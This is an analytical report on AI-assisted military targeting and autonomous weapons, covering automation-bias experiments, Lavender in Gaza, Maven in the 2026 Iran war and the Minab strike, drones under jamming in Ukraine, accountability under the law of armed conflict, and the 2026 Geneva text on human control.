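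Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. This figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, there should be about 519 trials with advice. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

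There are reasons to expect an officer approving real targets to do worse than the cadets. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while an officer using targeting software usually sees the software's suggestion first. The cadets also had a picture and a guide to check it against. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which gave them reason to be wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

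### Seconds per target in Gaza

The war in Gaza drew public attention to how long people spend reviewing targets marked by military AI. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

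Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second account. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They discuss this only in a footnote, and neither side has released records that would settle it.

The dispute matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. If officers had too little time, the remedy is to give them more. But if commanders accepted any identification that was 80% certain, an officer could spend an hour confirming that each file met the standard and still approve one wrong target in five, so only a stricter standard would help.

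### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The figure of 1,000 Iranian targets struck on the first day with Maven's help comes from a *Washington Post* report, reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Maven's software included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder, the *Post* also reported that the system had suggested "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. The 1,000 is therefore the number of targets that US forces struck with some help from AI, not the number that AI found.

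The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that commanders keep the final decision, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. His reported statement does not cover how long they take to decide or what they check. None of these reports gives a review time per target.

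The number of people involved may matter as much as the time. Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. On a traditional mission such as the F-16's, control is spread over many people, any of whom might notice that something is wrong. If software does most of their work, there are fewer chances to notice a problem, even if the last person in the chain is as careful as before.

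The worst known error of the war came on its first day, 28 February 2026, when two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. The reviewers found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, so the article's title overstates their finding about AI.

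Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. Both could be true, but an officer who approves a target using the same outdated images as the software is unlikely to notice that the building is a school. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position.

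The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures, and that one remedy is to use more AI to verify intelligence. This could work if the second system draws on newer or different information, but it is likely to confirm the same mistake if it uses the same database.

A single disaster cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less harmful overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased afterwards and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the United States keeps secret which strikes the software aided, so he could not separate the software's effect from those of other changes in the campaign.

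Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor who lost an arm said that he and the two friends killed in the strike were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The software may have worked as intended, since there was a vehicle, but people were responsible for determining who was in it.

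### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming drives the move towards autonomy more than the number of targets does. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise. The link is often weakest near the target, because defenders put jammers there and a drone that flies low can lose its line of sight to the pilot. Many drones therefore lose contact during the final approach, when the pilot most needs the link.

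One solution to jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, though the cable can snag or break. Another is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if it searches for its own targets after losing contact.

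Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. But when jamming cuts the link to a drone, the pilot cannot call off the attack, and the only control left is whatever limits people set beforehand.

How far Ukraine and Russia have moved toward autonomous weapons is less clear than the many announcements suggest. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, titled its survey of both countries' efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That survey is eighteen months old, and drone technology in this war changes within weeks. The better-documented uses of AI in Ukraine are advisory. Kahn and colleagues mention Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data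 from battlefield sensors and recommend actions to people. However, a Ukrainian drone developer has compared the Minab strike to a danger familiar from semi-autonomous warfare, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

### The case for requiring less approval

So far the evidence mostly concerns people who trusted machines too much. Defenders of autonomy can reply that people also make terrible decisions without a machine influencing them, and that waiting for human approval can lead to deaths.

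In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine could be more restrained than a soldier in such situations, because it has no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to save itself. It also doesn't get tired, unlike a Patriot operator on a long shift.

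Speed matters most in missile defence. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action, though Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

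Patriot's record in 2003 can even support this side. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused any damage or deaths. Its two mistakes killed three people. If the nine missiles would together have killed more than three, the system saved more lives than it took. On these numbers, a rule that prevented both mistakes by making Patriot too slow to stop the missiles would probably have led to more deaths.

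The British inquiry thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower, which would have protected the Tornado without slowing the defence against ballistic missiles. Better communications would also have helped. The example is a good argument against making human approval the only safeguard, but a weaker argument for removing people altogether.

The argument about missiles is also hard to extend to people and vehicles on the ground. A ballistic missile follows a distinctive path and is always a threat, but a lorry or a person can gain legal protection without looking any different to a sensor.

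Greater precision might not reduce total harm, because armies may use it to attack more often. Suppose 2% of strikes hit the wrong target, and better software halves this to 1%. If the army also strikes ten times as many targets, as CSIS says Maven made possible, the number of errors rises from two in 100 strikes to ten in 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. More strikes might save lives by shortening a war, but the war with Iran was still going on in November 2026.

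### Evidence that could decide the matter

The most useful evidence for settling the argument would be how often human reviewers catch a machine's errors under realistic conditions and how often they wrongly block its correct decisions. An army could measure both in exercises by secretly mixing false targets into the list that its officers review. It could vary the time per target, or ask half of the officers to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. The results would replace the invented catch rates in the earlier example of the munition and its reviewers. The West Point experiment is a step in this direction, but its participants were students looking at drawings of aircraft.

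Measuring how much harm each arrangement causes in war requires comparing similar strikes made with different amounts of automation and human review, and having someone independent establish whom they killed. Exercises would not provide this evidence, but the war with Iran has probably produced enough cases. If 1% of its first 13,000 targets were mistakes, there would be about 130 mistakes to study, and software records might show who approved each one and how quickly.

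Outsiders cannot do this work at present. The Pentagon has not published its review of Minab or said which strikes Maven aided. Only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's classified report on the Patriot accidents is public.

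## Whether existing law already requires human control

No treaty in force expressly requires human control of autonomous weapons. Supporters and opponents of such a requirement both cite the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they disagree about what those rules imply when a weapon finds its own targets.

The disagreement matters even when an attack goes well. Suppose an army releases a well-tested weapon for a week with nobody watching it, and it destroys only tanks. If human control is a separate legal duty, the launch was unlawful anyway. If control is only a means of obeying the other rules, a critic would have to show that the launch broke one of them.

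### The argument that it does

Both sides accept that the law of armed conflict binds people and states. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) states that the law's requirements impose duties on combatants, not machines. Software therefore cannot fulfill the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in most detail, requires precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that machines may do technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on.

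The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after the planning is done. The ICRC infers from this that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Human Rights Watch drew a stricter conclusion at the May 2025 consultation, arguing that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before".

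The ICRC accepts a judgement that the user makes when activating the weapon, provided that tight limits let the user foresee every possible strike. But it does not accept the weapon's design as an excuse for a missing precaution. Suppose an army has both the Harpy, which attacks radars without an operator watching, and the Harop, whose operator can abort the dive. If civilians may be near the radar and using the Harop is feasible, the duty to take precautions may require the army to choose it.

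The weak point of this argument is that the rules set no maximum interval between judgement and strike. The United States compares autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines, which soldiers may lawfully lay without knowing which tank will set them off. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) uses mines to argue the opposite. A 1907 convention restricted sea mines that did not become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and the 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. These treaties show that states have long worried about weapons that nobody controls. But states responded with special rules, which suggests that the general rules did not clearly solve the problem.

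Governments also disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, and says all of these attacks begin at activation. The United States replies that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack, and it weighs the civilian harm expected from using the weapon against the expected advantage.

Suppose a commander expects a weapon to destroy ten military lorries, nine in open country and one beside a market, where the strike would probably kill eight civilians. The ICRC would weigh those eight deaths against the value of destroying that lorry alone, unless the strikes were together meant to destroy a single larger objective, such as an air-defence network. The American approach seems to let the commander weigh the deaths against the value of destroying all ten.

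### What the Red Cross would add

Since May 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

One proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC already considers these weapons unlawful, because using one is "tantamount to blind firing". It is particularly concerned about software that changes its behaviour after an attack begins, and about swarms that behave in ways nobody designed. Its examples also include weapons that use machine learning in general, which seems too broad, because an army can freeze a trained image-recognition program before launch. The program may still be hard to explain, but it no longer changes, so testers can measure how often it fails.

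The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoot. Even people disagree about such signals. France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target if the motive is to help the enemy, but not if it is profit. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of violations. That is a strong reason for a ban, but it doesn't show that every use is already illegal, because a weapon guarding an empty stretch of desert might hit only soldiers who are still fighting.

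All other autonomous weapons would face these limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A hotel that houses troops for a night would not qualify.
- Users would have to restrict how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it strikes.
- Users could activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
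- A person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Otherwise it would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

The July 2026 draft of the Geneva report omitted both the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects. In August the ICRC proposed wording for both. The proposed ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

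The ICRC holds that existing law requires human judgement but "does not hold all the answers", and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. Opponents of new rules can ask why they are needed if the law already requires human control. A treaty would settle some of the disagreements between states and add protections that the present rules do not clearly contain.

### The argument that existing law is enough

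The United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that militaries have for decades used weapons that select and attack targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot defence systems, without legal controversy. Patriot's accidental attacks on an ally's military aircraft in 2003 do little to refute this, since the rules that protect civilians do not cover such accidents. But these systems' long record against missiles is weak evidence about the legality of weapons that search for vehicles on a road.

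At the May 2025 consultation, the American delegation said that no treaty or customary rule requires human control, and that control is only one way of complying with the law. According to Varella, Britain and Australia agreed that no such rule exists but supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia called control a means of compliance, and Britain considered it essential to compliance. In their view, an army without control will probably break the law, even though control is not a separate legal duty.

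The United States asks whether it was reasonable to rely on the machine, rather than applying a standard of human control. In a 2019 paper, it considers how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports the software's answer, and how urgent the decision is. If the software is often wrong, the context contradicts its answer and there is time to wait, an immediate strike would not be reasonable. The same reasoning can favour autonomy. The United States suggests that if an autonomous weapon would hit fewer civilians than artillery, using it might itself be a precaution the attacker should take.

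*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith alone is a low standard, because a commander can sincerely trust bad software, as the Patriot crews did. The American position therefore depends on its other requirement, due diligence, which would oblige someone to find out how often the software fails.

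Russia's position is less specific than the American test, which at least includes things that an investigator could check. In 2021, Russia wrote that the law of armed conflict did not need "to be modernized or adapted" for highly autonomous weapons. Its 2024 submission called human control an important constraint but left the forms and methods of control to each state. Russia wanted these weapons to allow intervention by a human operator or an "upper-level control system", without specifying in that passage whether a human must run that system. It repeated the main points in September 2026, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this position, every state can say that it keeps human control, and other states have no standard for disputing it.

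Existing law is also not exactly the same for every state, which weakens the claim that it is sufficient. Turkey and the United States, for example, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Many of the Protocol's rules bind non-members too, as customary law, but states dispute which ones and how far. According to the United Nations transcript, before the Group of Experts adopted its 2026 report, Turkey stated that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. It added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law.

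### Who answers for a misread ambulance

Suppose a brigade launches an autonomous munition to search a stretch of road for armoured troop carriers. The software mistakes an ambulance for a carrier, and the strike kills the crew and their patient. The ambulance was doing medical work, so nobody could lawfully have chosen it as a target.

The deaths alone do not prove that anyone broke the law. According to the *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not a violation "as such", and a decision must be judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Under the ICRC's approach, the launch was an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, or did not know what might trigger it. Under both approaches, an investigator would ask what people knew, or should have found out,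 before the launch.

To convict the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must usually prove more than carelessness. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while some other tribunals have accepted recklessness for certain crimes. A test report showing that the software often confused ambulances with carriers would be strong evidence if the commander had read it and launched anyway. If the commander never asked for the report, a criminal conviction would be harder to obtain, though an army could still punish the commander for neglect of duty.

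Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not make a commander liable for a weapon's error alone. It would apply if the operators knowingly launched the munition at ambulances and the commander let them.

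The operator's criminal liability depends largely on what the screen showed. If a live picture showed the ambulance's markings and the operator had ten seconds to abort, a prosecutor could try to prove that the operator recognised it and deliberately let the strike continue. If jamming had cut the link, only the operator's part in the launch would matter.

The United States considers designers and developers, among others, responsible for their own decisions under the law of armed conflict. But a programmer may have written the faulty code years before the war, and a prosecutor would have to connect that work to a crime and prove that the programmer had the knowledge the crime requires. A programmer who hid failed tests is easier to blame than one who missed an error. Victims could instead sue the manufacturer, but they would normally need to show a defect or negligence. They may lack access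 to the software, and some countries' laws shield military contractors from such claims.

A claim against the state avoids most of these problems, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The claimant need not identify a guilty individual or, for most of these rules, prove intent. The claimant must still prove that the state broke an obligation, for example by failing to take a feasible precaution. If the army could easily have excluded the ambulance route from the search area, the claim is fairly strong. Finding a court to hear it is harder, because foreign courts usually grant states immunity for military acts and international courts need the state's consent.

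### How large the accountability gap is

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the accountability argument in 2007. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a machine is autonomous enough, its programmer cannot foresee what it will do and its commander cannot control it, so blaming either is unfair, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong.

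Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that people who intentionally misused an autonomous weapon could be held criminally liable but most others could not, and that immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect would block civil claims. The chair of the Geneva talks told Reuters in March 2026, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states still want new rules for this reason.

The best reply to Sparrow is that launching a weapon is itself a decision. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is to blame for the launch. If its behaviour is predictable, the commander can be held responsible for the foreseeable results. The United States adds that using a machine does not excuse anyone, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. In the ambulance case, a log might show the image that the software misread, the settings and who activated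 the munition, though this would help outsiders only if the army released it.

The reply does not cover a careful commander who launches a well-tested weapon that makes a rare mistake. Perhaps no one is guilty of anything in that case. The same gap arises when a pilot makes an honest and reasonable mistake or a guided bomb's fin jams, but autonomy could make it larger. If an army knows that its munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and the munition examines 50,000 civilian vehicles during a war, the army should expect about 50 mistakes. No one intends any particular mistake, and each commander may see too few to notice a pattern.

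Criminal trials are poorly suited to that problem. The law could require states to compensate victims of such mistakes without proof of fault, and to publish error rates, which would help prevent more of them. Neither duty depends on finding a guilty person. Present law does not clearly impose either, so this part of the gap is real even if Sparrow overstated the rest.

### What a legal review can test

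In a legal review, a state checks before fielding a weapon whether its forces can use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to conduct one when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. The United States does not regard this requirement as customary law but reviews its weapons anyway. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates that these reviews are a legal obligation for parties to the Protocol.

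Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature, and whether tests show that it works as expected where the army plans to use it. They can attach conditions. For the troop-carrier munition, they might forbid its use near towns or require a list of hospital routes.

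A weapons review cannot decide whether a future attack will be proportionate, since nobody yet knows the target's value or who will be nearby, and it cannot guarantee that the army will respect the conditions it sets. Testing also has statistical limits. To be 95% confident that a munition misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single error, because a munition with exactly that error rate would still have a roughly 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Those trials must also resemble the battlefield, since tests on clean ambulances in good light reveal little about how the munition will classify one covered in mud.

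Software that changes after fielding makes this much harder. Suppose an update improves the munition's recognition of camouflaged carriers but makes it misidentify ambulances more often. The earlier tests would not show this because they were run on the old version. The ICRC therefore requires a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. The United States also recommends reviewing modified weapons, and existing weapons that forces want to use in significantly different ways. This second kind of review matters because a weapon can become unsafe without any change to its code, for instance if the enemy starts carrying troops in civilian vans.

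Armies could make repeated reviews manageable by freezing the software between updates and running a standard set of tests on each new version. They would have to refresh the tests, since developers may otherwise tune the software to pass them. This method fails for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because reviewers never see the version that strikes. Reviewers could approve such a weapon only if hard limits on its targets, area and time kept every possible version within the law.

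States have not agreed on how much a weapon can be modified before it should be reviewed again. After the Group of Experts adopted its report in September 2026, the United States and France listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work, according to the United Nations transcript. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, so even a perfect procedure would do little to reassure other governments.

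### Humanity and public conscience

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom and of "the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". The Group of Experts reaffirmed this principle for autonomous weapons in 2019.

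Nobody disputes that the clause defeats the argument that anything a treaty does not mention is lawful. The ambulance crew keeps its protection even though no treaty mentions the munition's software. Campaigners also use the clause to argue that letting a machine select people to kill offends human dignity and public conscience, and is therefore unlawful even if the machine makes no mistakes. L'Osservatorio's summary of the ICRC's ethical work under the clause lists the main concerns as the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

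The Martens clause probably cannot ban a weapon by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but did not derive a ban from it. Britain had told the court that the clause did not make a weapon illegal without some other rule, and Russia had argued that modern treaties had made it redundant. Many lawyers take a middle view and use the clause to choose between possible readings of an unclear rule. Used this way, it could support reading the duty to take precautions as requiring a recent human judgement.

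There is also no agreed way to establish what humanity and public conscience demand. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in August 2026. The United States draws a nearly opposite conclusion from the same principles, arguing that if a new technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refusing to. Better accuracy would address the fear of mistakes but not the objection that no machine should select a person to kill. The ICRC leaves the clause out of its legal analysis and gives ethical reasons separately when it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

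## The text on human control agreed in Geneva in 2026

On the night of 4 September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and requires "control and human judgement" over them. The text is not a treaty and binds no state. The Group of Governmental Experts wrote it as a report listing elements that a later agreement might include. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that in November the parties decided only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The September text was still the most detailed one on human control that the United States, Russia and China had accepted in these talks, so future negotiators will probably start from it.

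### From principles to prohibitions

The Group first agreed on common wording in eleven guiding principles, ten from 2018 and one from 2019, which SIPRI reprinted in its yearbook. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Armies should operate new weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use is lawful. The amount of interaction depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. Other principles cover legal reviews, hacking, and theft by terrorists, and another is that machines should not be described as if they were people.

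A government could accept all eleven without giving up any weapons. Supporters of new rules therefore promoted a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Group's 2023 report contained a mild form of both tiers. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises it, states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and they should limit the targets, duration and scope of the others.

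The two-tier approach is popular partly because it leaves open which weapons belong in the first tier. If states ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, they repeat existing law. The ICRC would also ban weapons that target people, which would be new. On 3 September 2026, the day before adoption, the Swiss delegate named the two-tier approach as one of three tests for the latest draft. The American delegate thought the draft met that test, according to a UN transcript. The United States could easily agree by then because the first tier mostly restated existing law.

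The draft of December 2025, for instance, prohibited attacks on civilians and the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. The law already forbids all of this for any weapon. The draft's most specific ban was on using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, which a commander would violate if he or she had no idea what a munition might hit.

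That draft also had a paragraph against states making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The bans that remained in the December draft covered only use, so a state could build such a weapon without breaching them, although a legal review ought to stop it.

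### Three years of drafts

The Group's mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements might become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or might not be used, so governments that opposed a treaty could help write them without conceding that there should be one.

In den Bosch combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text", first issued in July 2024, which he revised as the talks went on. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he later told delegates that the Group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. The Group also held many informal meetings. Revisions sometimes came on consecutive days. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions of different sections on 5 and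 6 March 2025, and two more versions of the definition on 3 and 4 September.

Successive drafts included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A paragraph that most delegations had supported for two years was therefore still provisional on the last day, when any of the 128 parties could reject the whole report over that paragraph.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

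The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report. The chair called it a "working characterization", and it changed a good deal after Article 36 welcomed the first version in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024).

| Version | What the system is | What it can do | The human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A weapon system | Select and engage a target | No further intervention by an operator after activation |
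| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components | Identify, select and engage a target | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" |
| September 2026 | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" | Identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

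In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari raises concerns about the words "operating together". He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it and would have fallen outside the earlier definition. The chair maintained that the new words have the same meaning and only avoid a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together without having been designed for each other.

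Suppose a drone's camera photographs a lorry, a distant computer classifies it as a rocket launcher, and a battery fires without anyone intervening. If a satellite supplies the picture the next day, the combination that counts as the weapon has changed, and Sari points out that it may be impossible to determine that combination in advance. Read literally, the definition might cover any sensor that could supply data for such an attack. States that must review new weapons might then have to review cameras and analysis software too. Sari does not consider this breadth a flaw in itself, but it is unclear whether the negotiators intended it. The definition could also cover some targeting software that normally only advises people, if it can send its results directly to a weapon.

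Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded how the Group understood the words "is capable of". According to a UN transcript, he said that they govern everything that follows, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function don't matter. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them. On this reading the Harop, a munition that can attack by itself or under an operator's supervision, is an autonomous weapon in both modes, even if an army promises to leave the autonomous mode switched off. But the definition doesn't ban anything, and an operator who watches the Harop's camera and can abort the dive provides much of the control that the rest of the text calls for.

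Whether a weapon meets the "loss of life" wording also depends on what it can do. A Harpy that hits an unstaffed radar kills nobody, but it is still covered because it could have killed a crew. Under the December draft, a weapon was already not excluded just because it was used only to damage objects or injure people. An interceptor that could hit only small uncrewed drones might not be covered.

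The last phrase, about intervention by a human being, leaves the same gap as the December draft. A state can still argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if an operator has to press a button before it fires.

The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which he said meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category of targets is different, because the system decides which objects belong to it. Suppose scouts have found six tanks in a wood. Sending a munition to destroy those six seems to fall under the exception, but sending it to destroy any tanks in the wood does not.

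This exception is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability, since the munition can do the same things in both cases. It is also unclear how the exception applies if the six tanks drive off and another column takes their place. The chair wanted delegates to read the sentences "together and consistently", but his explanation is a spoken statement for the record and not part of the paragraph. Another part of the definition allows for future understandings, so states can reopen these questions.

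### The control measures

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure control through five measures. They changed in different ways during 2026.

The first measure was a responsible chain of command. It included a human assessment of the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and due regard for ethical considerations. Israel found the combination confusing and wanted to keep only the chain of command, according to another UN transcript. On 3 September the chair split the measure in two. He hoped to make the chain of command more prominent, and he kept the rest as a separate item because many delegations considered it essential. The split may also have made the rest easier to delete, and the text reportedly deleted the next day closely resembles it.

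The second measure limited the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. During the final week, the chair proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. Supporters of the change thought "scale" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the reference restored, and Norway described a cap on engagements as a very practical way to make a weapon return to a human for new authorisation.

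A calculation with invented numbers supports Norway's position. If each strike has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong object, a weapon that may strike three times before someone checks on it has a 14% chance of making at least one mistake. If it instead finds and strikes 20 targets in the same area and time, that chance is 64%. A limit on area and time caps the number of strikes only if the commander knows roughly how many possible targets are there. The chair appears to have left the number of strikes out of his draft of 3 September. He described what seems to be this measure as essentially the wording of the 2023 report, and Digital Watch's summary of that report mentions only targets, duration and scope.

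Under the third measure, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of armed conflict, because software can make lawful adjustments within limits people set beforehand. The chair kept the requirement for human intervention but replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. The measure was still in the text on the evening of 4 September, when Turkey put its reading on record. In Turkey's view, a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a human authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation".

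Navigation is harmless, since a drone that flies around a storm has not changed its mission, but self-protection could widen the range of targets. If an officer sends a drone to attack radars and allows it to defend itself, it might fire at a lorry that it misidentifies as an air-defence gun. Turkey could say that the parameters never changed, and a critic could reply that the drone added a kind of target that nobody had assessed.

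Under the fourth measure, users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes that this was still in the draft at the start of the last session. The measure isn't among the deletions that newspapers later reported.

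The fifth measure had confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. In August, the ICRC complained that the limit on targets had been removed. During the early debates of the final week, it asked without success for the limit to be restored.

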